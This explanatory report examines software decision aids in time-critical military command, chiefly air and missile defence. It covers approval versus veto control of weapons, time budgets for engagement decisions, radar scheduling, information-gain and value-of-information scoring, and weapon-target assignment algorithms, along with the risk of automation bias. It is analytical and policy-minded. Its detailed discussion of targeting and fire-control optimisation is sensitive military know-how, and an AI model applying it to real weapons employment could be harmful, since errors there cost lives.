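# AI decision support in time-critical military command: allocating sensors and weapons, and the risk of automation bias

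## Which command decisions must be made in seconds?

Decision support in military command is software that helps an officer or operator decide what to do with the available forces. It collects sensor reports and estimates what is probably happening, and some more ambitious systems also recommend an action. It is a decision aid as long as a person makes the decision. Most command decisions leave hours or more for thought. The clearest exceptions are in air and missile defence, where someone has to decide what an approaching object is, whether to shoot at it and with what, before it arrives.

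The think tank CNAS (2021) traces this kind of decision support to SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE turned radar reports into a picture of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences within range could intercept them, and the operators then gave the order. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries now use automatic air defences, which can react to an incoming threat faster than a human operator.

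Much of this software is not AI in today's sense. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, both air defence systems, can identify and engage objects using criteria people set in advance. Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the logic of the system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. With both rule-based systems and neural networks, there is a worry that operators will show automation bias, which means relying on a decision aid more than its accuracy warrants.

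### One object, from detection to assessment

*Combat resource allocation planning in naval engagements* (Benaskeur, Bossé and Blodgett, 2007), a Canadian study of how a frigate might defend itself, divides the defence into a sequence of functions. The sequence is easiest to follow with a single missile coming over the horizon.

Detection comes first. It relies on sensors, which are devices that observe the surroundings, such as a radar, an infrared camera or a receiver that picks up other people's radar signals. Software separates real echoes from noise. People do little at this point, having mostly done their part earlier by setting which areas to search and how often. Software also handles sensor management, the moment-by-moment choice of which sensor observes what, and for how long.

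One radar echo is only a dot, so the system must next track the object. The software predicts where the object will be a moment later, the radar sends a beam there, and the new detection corrects the estimate. Smouse, Liu and Sylvester (2020), in *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Resource Management*, call this a track update. The result is a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Everyone further along works from the track, not the object itself, so a mistake in the track passes into every later step.

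Identification is the first step in which people play a large part. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how an Aegis operator can label a track as friend, unknown or hostile after looking at its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew can also switch on rules that assign the label without them. A separate rule removes tracks from the display if they match the criteria for false ones, such as echoes from weather. So even a crew that does all its own identification may be looking at a display that software has filtered. In Hawley's account of Patriot, people bring outside information and context to identification, which the radar cannot do.

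Threat evaluation then ranks the tracks by how dangerous they are to whatever the crew is defending. Benaskeur and colleagues define it as establishing an object's intent and capability, but their simulation instead ranked objects by how close they would pass to the ship and how soon they would get there. This shortcut is reasonable for missiles but worse for aircraft, because an airliner and a bomber can fly the same path. Telling them apart then depends on identification or on a person who doubts the ranking.

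The next decision is weapon-target assignment, the choice of which effector engages which threat. An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as an interceptor missile, a gun, or a jammer that confuses the missile's radar. Fire-control radars can be scarce too. *Combat Resource Management (11bm) Applied Research Project (ARP)* (Benaskeur, 2009) describes Canadian frigates whose missiles and 57 mm gun depend on two of these radars. Each radar can follow one target at a time, so even a ship with a full magazine can use these weapons against only two threats at once. Somebody also has to decide when each engagement starts. Benaskeur treats this as a separate problem, scheduling, though in practice the two overlap. The best pairing is too hard to find exactly in the time available, so software does the computing and a person accepts, changes or rejects the resulting course of action.

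After the weapon fires, a Patriot operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The last step is to assess whether the shot worked. Sensors search for the threat again, and software reports a probable kill or a miss. After a miss, the process returns to assignment with less time and one fewer interceptor.

### Approval control and veto control

A weapon system fires under either approval control, which requires a person to approve first, or veto control, which lets the system fire unless a person stops it in time.

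Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot will not fire unless the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Aegis has two similar settings, according to Kahn and colleagues. "Auto SM" identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who engage them manually. "Auto-Special" fires at any threat that meets set parameters, though a person can halt it.

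Approval control and veto control differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. An operator who responds too slowly lets a missile through under approval control, or a mistaken shot under veto control. The less time there is to respond, the more often the default determines the outcome.

Academic writers describe roughly the same arrangements as a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon, as defined in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), may engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One approval can therefore cover several targets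 and come well before the weapon reaches any of them.

The same machine can also fit different labels. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, as Just Security notes. The hardware would allow veto control, but the users have chosen approval control. A crew can also change from approval to veto control by turning a switch.

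### A time budget

Simple arithmetic shows when approval stops being practical. The numbers here are invented and round.

Suppose a missile is flying straight towards a ship at 300 metres per second. The ship's radar detects it at 25 km, and the crew must intercept it at least 5 km from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second. The missile takes about 67 seconds to reach the 5 km point and the interceptor takes about 6 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within about 60 seconds of detection. Tracking and processing take 15 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds to decide. If four such missiles arrive together and one person deals with them in turn, that person has about 11 seconds for each.

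| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from detection to the 5 km line | 67 s | 22 s |
| Interceptor's flight to that line | 6 s | 6 s |
| Latest launch after detection | 60 s | 16 s |
| Tracking and processing | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for the decision | 45 s | 1 s |
| Per missile, if four arrive together | 11 s | 0.25 s |

Tripling the speed cuts the time to decide by far more than two thirds, because the crew has only the time left over after tracking and the interceptor's flight, which take as long as before. Even the 45 seconds is generous, since it assumes that the crew will fire only once. If they want to see whether the first shot worked while they can still take a second, and checking takes 5 seconds, they must launch the first interceptor about 15 seconds earlier, which leaves 30 seconds to decide.

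A threat approaching at 900 metres per second leaves about one second to respond, which is too short for a human decision however the controls are designed. Approval would come too late, and a person would have no real chance to use a veto. People therefore have to decide beforehand, by writing a rule about which tracks to engage and choosing when to switch it on. They also have to notice when the current situation differs from the one the rule was written for.

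The published examples allow no more time than the invented one. Benaskeur and colleagues took two missiles flying at 850 metres per second. The one 28.3 km away would hit the ship in 33 seconds, and the one 8.7 km away in 10. The longer-range interceptor could not engage the nearer missile. The only other engagements their software listed against it were three salvos from the main gun and a burst from a short-range rapid-fire gun, all of which had to begin within the first 4.2 seconds. For ballistic missiles, which fall at very high speed, Hawley judges the process too complex and too short for direct human participation.

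Even when a defence has several minutes, people may not have time to make every decision. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) split the defence against a threat into 17 steps that require a decision and divided the available time equally among them. A fast drone detected by a long-range warning radar some 4,800 km away allowed 58.7 minutes, or about three and a half minutes a step, and they assigned every step to people. A hypersonic missile seen by a ship's radar allowed 1.5 minutes, or about five seconds a step, so they automated every step. For a ballistic missile that allowed 9.7 minutes, they set the automation of each step by how dangerous an error would be, which left people to choose the attack option and check whether friendly forces were too close.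 The steps took longer than 9.7 minutes in total, and the team concluded that commanders would have to accept more automation and more risk.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because nobody timed a person doing any of the steps. The three and a half minutes for a human decision comes from dividing the drone's 58.7 minutes by 17, and operators who could choose an attack option in 20 seconds might well have met the deadline. The conclusion is better supported in the 1.5-minute case, because five seconds is very little time for most of these judgements, even for the best crew.

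US policy already makes an exception for such cases. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on weapons that can select and engage targets, normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target objects, not people. The wording may change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

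### Why the plan keeps changing

The time budget assumes a fixed attack, with all the missiles known from the start. A real attack changes while the crew is responding to it. New tracks appear, others turn out to be decoys, a missile turns, or an interceptor misses. Any of these can make the current assignment of sensors and weapons to threats wrong, so the software computes it again. This repeated revision is all that engineers mean when they call allocation "adaptive".

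One of the simpler planners that Benaskeur and colleagues tested keeps a ranked list of threats and applies three rules. The most dangerous threat gets an interceptor missile and the main gun, the second gets an interceptor missile, and the short-range gun engages any threat within its range, one at a time. When assessment shows that the top threat has been destroyed, the weapons assigned to it pass to the next threat on the list, so a kill on one side of the ship can change what the software recommends on the other.

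Recomputing everything from scratch would take too long, so Benaskeur and colleagues sort possible surprises by how the software should handle them. A miss is both likely and dangerous, so the plan already includes a branch for it. For some other emergencies, the software stores only a quick reaction to stabilize the situation while it computes a full plan. It handles the rest only when they happen, or ignores them.

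Constant revision also causes problems. Smouse and colleagues point out that when several ships share the tracking of ballistic missiles, each new missile means solving the assignment problem again, but moving a missile that one ship is already following to another ship could wreck the first ship's fire control. Their method therefore keeps existing assignments and assigns only the new missile. They also consider manual coordination too slow to be useful when missiles arrive at short intervals. A console operator with 11 seconds to judge a recommendation may approve one that the software has just replaced, or may start reading again each time it changes and never finish.

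### Hours to decide, and too many targets

In planned strikes, time pressure comes from the number of targets rather than the urgency of any single decision. A staff choosing land targets for tomorrow's aircraft has hours or days, and can usually postpone a doubtful target by a day. But suppose ten analysts work an eight-hour shift, which gives them 4,800 minutes in total. If software proposes 20 targets, they can spend four hours on each. If it proposes 1,000, they have less than five minutes for each.

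Software such as the US military's Maven Smart System is used mainly for the work before and after aiming and firing weapons. Just Security observes that AI was already automating or advising on parts of this work in the 2026 war with Iran.

The two pressures call for different remedies. A commander can give each target more time by adding analysts or shortening the list, but cannot slow an incoming missile. The consequences of delay also differ. An air defence crew that holds fire to check may lose the ship, whereas a strike staff that waits usually loses an opportunity, which can be important if the target is about to move.

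The information behind a planned strike can go out of date before the weapons arrive. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation that a person approved as the target no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. A strike staff may have plenty of time to examine evidence that was correct only when it was collected, whereas in air defence the evidence is seconds old but there is no time to examine it.

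## How does software decide where sensors look next?

In air defence, information about an object is only as recent as a sensor's last look at it, and no radar can look everywhere at once. Hero and Cochran (2011), in *Sensor management*, explain that choosing where to look becomes a problem when a system cannot use all its resources all the time but can change what it does in response to earlier measurements. A radar with a rotating antenna leaves little to choose, because it sweeps past every object once per turn. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can jump between distant parts of the sky without moving the antenna. If each look lasts 20 milliseconds, the next direction must be chosen 50 times a second, which is too fast for a human operator, so software has to do it.

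### A fixed budget of time

In a repeating loop, the software predicts where each tracked object will be and how uncertain that prediction is, scores the looks the radar could take next, schedules the best ones, and updates the tracks with the results.

Uncertainty about an object's position grows between looks because the object may turn or change speed. In the motion model of *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026), the position error from an unforeseen manoeuvre grows with the square of the time between looks. An aircraft that starts turning at 5 g, or about 50 metres per second squared, is 25 metres from its predicted position after one second and 100 metres after two.

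A look reduces the uncertainty again. In one dimension, combining a prediction with variance P and a measurement with variance R gives an estimate with variance P × R / (P + R). For example, a prediction with a typical error of 100 metres and a measurement with a typical error of 50 metres combine into an estimate with a typical error of about 45 metres. Longer looks give better measurements. In the same model, the strength of the echo relative to noise is proportional to the length of the look and falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away needs a look 16 times as long for a measurement of the same quality.

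Suppose a radar spends 20 milliseconds on each of 30 tracks every second, and one full search of the sky needs 4 seconds of radar time. Tracking takes 600 milliseconds of each second, or 60% of the radar's time, which leaves 40% for searching for new objects. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier time budget.

| Tracks | Looks at each track | Time on tracking | Time left for search | Duration of one full search |
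| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Every second | 60% | 40% | 10 s |
| 40 | Every second | 80% | 20% | 20 s |
| 45 | Every second | 90% | 10% | 40 s |
| 50 | Every second | 100% | 0% | Never finishes |
| 50 | Every 2 seconds | 50% | 50% | 8 s |

Adding twenty more tracks stops the search altogether, but long delays in detection begin well before that. With 45 tracks, a missile that comes over the horizon just after the beam has passed can go unseen for 40 seconds. For the missile in the earlier example, which travels at 300 metres per second, that delay would cut the crew's time to decide from 45 seconds to about 5.

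The radar can search less or look at each track less often, according to documentation from MathWorks, which sells radar simulation software. Looking at each track every two seconds restores the search in the last row of the table, but the turning aircraft is then 100 metres from its predicted position instead of 25. If the software treats all tracks alike, an attacker can delay the radar's detection of new missiles by sending enough decoys.

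### Priority rules and deadlines

Dividing the radar's time by a fixed order of priority takes the least computing, since the software only has to keep its queues in order. Smouse and colleagues describe older naval software that fills each short scheduling interval from the highest-priority queue and moves to the next queue only when that one is empty. But if the top queue never empties, the radar never gets to the tasks below it.

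Their own scheduler works with deadlines. Each look at a track has a requested time with a little slack on either side, so the software places these looks first, usually starting with the earliest deadline. It fills the gaps with search, which has no exact deadline but should complete each sweep within a set time. When there are several kinds of search, the software calculates how far each has fallen behind and runs the one that is furthest behind. For example, if a sweep contains 3.2 seconds of looks and should finish in 8 seconds, the radar should have done 1.6 seconds of looks after 4 seconds. If it has done only 1.4, the sweep is 0.2 seconds behind.

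The scheduler also needs little computation, because it makes a single pass and does not look ahead. It prevents one kind of search from crowding out another, but it always ranks looks at tracks above search. If 50 tracks took up all the sensor's time, there would be no gaps for search, and someone would still have to decide which tracks could wait. Smouse and colleagues accept that heavy loads may need further prioritisation.

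### Expected information gain

Neither method estimates how much the crew would learn from a look. Greedy information gain does, and always chooses the single look with the highest expected gain. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a contact (a detected object) that is hostile with probability p and friendly otherwise, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit at 50% probability and falls to zero at certainty. The expected information gain of a look is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the look, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) credits the statistician Lindley with first using this quantity, which Claude Shannon had defined for communication, to measure how informative an experiment is.

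Suppose the radar has time to look at only one of two contacts, and a look identifies a contact correctly 90% of the time, whether the contact is hostile or friendly.

- One contact has a 50% chance of being hostile, so its entropy is 1 bit. After the look, the probability is either 90% or 10%, and both leave 0.47 bits. The expected gain is 0.53 bits.
- The other has a 95% chance of being hostile, so its entropy is only 0.29 bits. There is an 86% chance that the result will be "hostile", which raises the probability to 99.4%, and a 14% chance that it will be "friendly", which lowers it to 68%. On average 0.17 bits remain, so the expected gain is about 0.12 bits.

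The greedy method therefore looks at the 50% contact.

The greedy method, which picks the best next look without planning further ahead, needs a lot of computing because it has to work out what each possible look might show and what it would then conclude. In *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance*, Starodubov, Prabowo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much computing this took in a simulated Cypriot marina, where software followed one small boat using three cameras and two lidars (sensors that measure distance with a laser). The software could switch on one of the five sensors each second. For each candidate, the greedy method copied the tracking software's current estimate and simulated both a detection and a miss. This took more arithmetic than switching on all five sensors and processing everything they produced. The method can still be worthwhile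 if sensor time is scarcer than computing, as it is for a busy radar.

### Planning ahead

Greedy selection ignores how one look affects the value of later ones. If an aircraft is about to disappear behind a hill, it may be worth looking at now even though its track is good, because an aircraft in the open with a less certain track can wait two seconds.

The standard mathematical description of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The true situation is hidden, so the software keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over what might be out there. Each look produces a result that changes the belief, and each belief has a value that depends on the best looks still to come:

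V(b) = max over looks a of [ r(b, a) + γ × the average of V(b′) over the possible results ].

Here b is the current belief, r(b, a) is the immediate benefit of look a, b′ is the belief after the result, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) applies this description to several sensors tracking many targets, and scores plans by missed targets, false targets and errors in target position.

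Exact planning soon becomes impossible. With 50 tracks and two possible results per look, there are 100 branches to consider one step ahead, 10,000 two steps ahead and 10 billion five steps ahead. Software can instead explore only some of them. *QoS based resource management for concurrent operation using MCTS* (2025) does this with Monte Carlo tree search to divide an antenna's time among radar, electronic warfare and communication tasks. The search can stop at any moment, which is useful when the next look is due in milliseconds.

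The other remedy is to do most of the computing beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a neural network trains in simulation, where it is rewarded for good results, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that turns the current belief directly into a choice. Starodubov and colleagues trained theirs in about eight hours on one workstation. Their policy tracked the boat about as well as the greedy method, to within 2 metres of position error and 2% of time with the track lost, and needed less arithmetic per decision. The greedy method was about a metre more accurate in the two zones nearer the sensors. In the farthest zone, both methods lost the track about 45% of the time, as did leaving every sensor on. This was largely because the boat was often where no sensor could detect it, a problem that better scheduling cannot fix.

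Lu and colleagues tested a learned policy on the harder problem of dividing a radar's time between tracking and search. In every 2.5-second cycle, their network chose how long to spend on each of up to five tracks and left the rest for search. The reward in training fell with tracking error and with the number of undetected targets. It also included a penalty for tracking time, which rose whenever tracking exceeded its time budget and fell when it stayed under. They compared the network with an equal split of tracking time, a split proportional to distance, and an optimiser that recalculated the best split for tracking in each cycle.

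The radar took an average of 6 seconds to establish a track on a new target under the learned policy, compared with 10.5 seconds under the equal split, 14.7 under the distance rule and 20.3 under the optimiser. The network took 1.9 milliseconds per decision and the optimiser took 5.4.

These figures make the network look better than it is. The other methods had to give search a fixed share of the time whenever the radar was tracking anything, while the network could search more when it had few tracks. The optimiser beat the network in three of the four scenarios on the combined score of tracking error and missed targets, which the network was trained to improve. The distance rule, which needs no training, came within about 2% of the network in the basic scenario. The network's speed advantage also hardly matters when a cycle lasts 2.5 seconds. Targets in the basic scenario moved at 0.5 to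 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace, so the experiment provides little evidence about missiles. It is good evidence for letting the split between search and tracking vary, but a simpler scheduler could probably do that too.

### The confident mistake

If the contact with an estimated 95% chance of being hostile is really a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, the software may leave the mistake uncorrected. Because the estimate is already high, another look has a low information score, so the radar spends its time elsewhere and the crew continues to see a hostile track. But another look would have a 90% chance of identifying the aircraft as friendly, which would lower the estimated probability that it is hostile to 68%. That might be enough to stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft, as crews have done in real wars.

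Software can instead score a look by how much it would improve the decision. The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision without the look, minus the expected loss with it. *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) gives the rule of asking for information when its value exceeds the loss from getting it. For a radar, that loss comes mostly from taking time away from other looks. Reducing entropy is a special case in which uncertainty itself is the loss.

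In this example, holding fire on a hostile contact has a penalty of 1, and shooting a friendly one has a penalty of 1, 5 or 10.

| Cost of shooting a friendly | Value of looking at the 50% contact | Value of looking at the 95% contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the bottom row, a shot is justified only if the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A single look cannot raise a 50% probability above 90%, so the crew would hold fire whatever the result, and the look has no value. At 95%, the crew would shoot without a look, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With a look, they would shoot only if the result was "hostile". The expected loss would then be 0.145, made up of 0.05 for friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile and 0.095 for hostile aircraft wrongly spared. The look therefore reduces the expected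 loss by about 0.36.

Information gain picks the same contact as the decision score until shooting a friendly is nearly six times as bad as sparing a hostile. Beyond that, it picks the wrong one. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of a defender protecting several nodes. Sensing a node was most valuable when the chance of a threat was about 10%, because the defender would otherwise have neglected that node.

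Some radar researchers have moved towards scoring decisions. In *Exploration of Bayes Risk-Based Radar Resource Management for Multi-Target Track Maintenance*, Chioccarello, Driessen and Yarovoy (2025) object that scoring by track accuracy can favour distant targets simply because their position errors are larger, and that users find entropy hard to relate to what they need. In their method, which the defence company Thales partly funded, the user sets one penalty for dropping a real track and another for keeping a false one. When they made both penalties fade for targets beyond 10 km, the software moved radar time from fast targets flying away to slower ones closer in.

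*Bayes Risk-Based Radar Resource Management for Joint Multi-Target Track Maintenance and Classification* (Jaspers, 2026), a master's thesis at the same university, adds penalties for confusing one class of target with another. Over seven simulated scenarios, the method reduced the total penalty for errors by about 4% to 30% compared with giving every target equal time. The reduction was largest when mistakes about nearby targets carried larger penalties. However, Jaspers did not compare the method with information gain, so the thesis does not show whether scoring decisions works better in practice. He also judged both allocations by the penalty his method was built to reduce, which gave it an advantage.

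Scoring looks by their effect on decisions does not correct overconfidence. In one of Jaspers's scenarios, the software spent no more time on classification once the probabilities had settled on a class. That is efficient if the class is right. But suppose the software gives a friendly aircraft a 99.5% chance of being hostile. If shooting a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as sparing a hostile one, the probability must be above 91% to justify shooting. One "friendly" result would lower it only to 95.7%, so the decision would stay the same and the value of the look is zero.

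Two "friendly" results in a row would lower the probability to 71% and stop the shot. A planner that considers pairs of looks would therefore assign a value of about 0.03, on the same scale, to taking the first look, while a planner that considers one look at a time would assign it none. Jaspers and Chioccarello and colleagues both plan only one step ahead. Planning further ahead helps up to a point, but it relies on the same mistaken probability, and if that probability is extreme enough, no practical number of looks will seem worthwhile.

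This is a good argument for adding a simple rule to the scoring system, such as requiring a fresh look before any engagement, however certain the identification appears. With the figures used here, the rule would take 20 milliseconds of radar time. The fresh look is only useful if it could give a different answer. The arithmetic above assumes that errors are independent from one look to the next, but a broken transponder will also fail to answer the second query. Evidence from a different kind of sensor, or from a radar in another location, would be a better check.

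### Sharing the work among several radars

When several ships defend the same area, the software also has to choose which radar tracks which object. Suppose two ships can each track 10 ballistic missiles, and 12 arrive from one direction. If each ship covers its own sector, one is overloaded while the other tracks nothing. If their sectors overlap and nobody coordinates, both ships may track the same 10 missiles and leave the other two untracked. Smouse and colleagues warn that overlap can also lead both ships to fire at the same missile.

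Assigning ships' radars to missiles can be treated as a generalised assignment problem. Each pairing of ship i with missile j has a benefit p and uses an amount w of that ship's radar capacity. The software looks for the pairings with the largest total benefit that give every missile exactly one ship and keep every ship within its capacity. In the example, any split that gives neither ship more than 10 missiles would do, such as six each.

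Because the method never reassigns a missile that a ship is already tracking, it assigns missiles in the order they appear, each to the best available ship. It uses messages the ships already exchange and gives the operator a recommendation. Smouse and colleagues report that it came close to ideal coordination in simulated raids and helped even with only two ships, but they give no figures. They expected the US Navy to field it in 2020.

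*Game-theoretic High-Level Distributed Fusion* (Chin, 2009), a report for the US Air Force, treats each sensor as a player in a game, competing or cooperating with the others over which sensor observes what. Chin also tried to fix a fault in the scoring, because studies had suggested that sensor managers were of limited value when they worked only to maintain tracks and ignored the wider situation.

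That fault also affects coordination. Removing duplicate tracking frees radar time, but two radars following the same aircraft can provide separate evidence about what it is. If one radar follows it and sends the track to every ship, the crews will all see the same label, so their agreement will not be further evidence that the label is right. The loss is small for a ballistic missile, which is hard to mistake for an airliner. But if the coordination score counts only how many objects the force can track, the software will tend to remove the second radar's track even for aircraft, because the score doesn't count the extra evidence.

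## How does software match weapons to threats?

Once the sensors have produced a set of tracks, weapon-target assignment software proposes which weapon should engage which threat. An interceptor assigned to one missile is unavailable for another, and a second interceptor assigned to the same missile adds less protection than the first. The software therefore has to score whole assignments instead of picking the best weapon for each threat separately.

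### The formula

The problem entered operations research with *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958). In the static version, the software knows all the threats from the start and every weapon fires once. It looks for the assignment that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter i stands for a weapon and j for a threat. Vⱼ is the value of threat j, roughly the harm the defender expects if it gets through. The kill probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys threat j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the threat survives that weapon. The software sets only xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i fires at threat j and 0 if it does not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons aimed elsewhere do not change the product. Π multiplies the survival chances of one threat over all the weapons, and Σ adds up the results over all the threats. The software assigns each weapon to exactly one threat,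 or to at most one if the crew may hold weapons back.

For example, if two weapons engage a threat with a value of 10, and each has an 80% chance of destroying it, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The first weapon removes 8 units of expected value and the second only 1.6.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the shots succeed or fail independently. Benaskeur gives two naval exceptions. Jamming a missile's radar works better in combination with chaff, a cloud of reflective material, than the formula predicts. But chaff can shorten the range of the ship's own fire-control radar and spoil a shot. Errors in the track could matter more than either. In the example, the formula gives the threat a 4% chance of surviving both interceptors. If the track is wrong 10% of the time, and both interceptors miss whenever it is, the threat survives about 11% of the time, even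 though each interceptor still has an 80% chance of a kill overall.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can measure V directly. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) explains that threat evaluation can estimate how likely each object is to strike a defended site. But someone must still decide how much worse it would be to lose a command post than a fuel depot.

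In *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz (2025) of the German Aerospace Center gave every target and every defended asset a number between 0 and 1. They balanced three goals: intercepting threats early, keeping them away from assets and keeping the interceptors fast. They report that they weighted these goals by hand and planned to use a systematic method later.

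The results also depend on whether value is assigned to the incoming threats or to the assets being defended. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans study a version that assigns value to the assets and minimises the damage to them. Suppose two missiles are heading for the same radar station and either would destroy it. Stopping only one would not save the station, but a formula that assigned value to each missile would still count it as a gain.

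Kill probabilities are uncertain too. The software in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) takes these probabilities from libraries of threats and weapons. According to *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty*, most military information of this kind comes from training, tests, exercises, past events and personal experience, but most research on the problem treats the inputs as certain.

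### A worked example

Suppose a crew has two weapons, A and B, and faces two threats. Each cell gives the kill probability and the average threat value that one shot would remove. The numbers are invented.

| | Threat 1 (value 10) | Threat 2 (value 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon A | 80%, removes 8 | 75%, removes 6 |
| Weapon B | 70%, removes 7 | 20%, removes 1.6 |

The greedy method picks the best single shot each time, so it first fires A at threat 1, which removes 8 units. B would then remove 1.6 units from threat 2 but only 1.4 from threat 1, which A has probably destroyed already. It therefore fires B at threat 2, for a total of 9.6 units out of 18.

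The best assignment swaps the weapons. B removes 7 units from threat 1 and A removes 6 from threat 2, for a total of 13. The greedy method used A on a threat B could handle almost as well, and left B with one it could hardly hit.

One alternative objective in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) is to maximise the probability of hitting every target. The swap also does better on this objective, raising the chance of stopping both threats from 16% to 52.5%.

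The better plan stays the best for any value of threat 2 (V₂) between 3.2 and 140. Below that range both weapons should go to threat 1, and above it both should go to threat 2. A crew who doubted the value of 8 would find this range useful, but the recommendation "A to threat 2, B to threat 1" leaves it out.

### Finding the best assignment

With two weapons and two threats, the software can check all four assignments. With 20 of each, there are about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than three billion years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, as Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) recount in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*. No known method is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem, although many individual cases can still be easy. A method that was fast on every case would also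 provide a fast way to solve a huge family of other hard problems.

The product in the formula makes the problem hard when weapons differ and several can be fired at the same threat. If each threat can receive at most one weapon, the score becomes a simple sum and fast methods can solve the problem. If all the weapons are identical, a greedy method that assigns each one in turn to the threat where it helps most gives the best answer, because each extra shot at a threat is worth less than the one before.

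Manne found that linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of sums, would usually give a close approximation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum but leaves an exponential curve in the score. The software can replace the curve with short straight lines, and using more lines makes the answer more accurate.

Exact methods avoid checking most assignments. In branch and bound, the software fixes some of the choices and calculates an optimistic limit on how well any plan with those choices could do, for example by scoring every shot as if it came from the best weapon for its target. If this limit is worse than a complete plan it has already found, it discards every assignment that includes those choices. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with up to 80 of each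 exactly, and came close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds.

Newer methods work with packages, which are sets of weapons for one threat, such as "A and B at threat 1". The software calculates each package's score in advance, so the search for the best combination no longer has to handle the product. There are far too many packages to list, so the software starts with a few and finds the best combination of them. From that solution it derives a value for each weapon, which reflects how useful the weapon would be elsewhere. It then adds any package whose score exceeds the combined value of its weapons, and repeats the process until no such packages remain. Branching settles any choices that still come out as fractions, such as half an interceptor for each of two threats.

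Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, used this approach to solve problems in seconds that had previously taken hours. The approach could handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Pytlak and colleagues tested a version of it on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Weapons | Threats | Time to solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
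| 20 | 10 | 0.005 s |
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 s |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 s |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 s |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,169 s |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 184 s |

Adding 2,500 weapons to the case with 5,000 of each made solving it take more than 50 times as long, so size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty. A simpler method based on straight-line approximation stayed within about 1.2% of the best score when it started from good initial packages. These scores measure how close a plan comes to the formula's optimum, not how well it would work against real missiles or how it compares with a human crew's plan.

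Computing time no longer prevents a single ship from solving the static formula. In 2009 Benaskeur thought that even supercomputers could not find optimal solutions in real time, but finding one for 20 weapons and 10 threats now takes five milliseconds. A real ship has further limits, such as the Canadian frigates' two fire-control radars, and must schedule each shot. Pytlak and colleagues note that such constraints are much harder to add to the fastest method than to the slower approximate one.

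### Greedy choice, searches and learned policies

Greedy choice is still attractive because it is simple and because, by a general theorem about diminishing returns, it always removes at least half as much threat value as the best assignment. In the worked example, it removed 74% as much.

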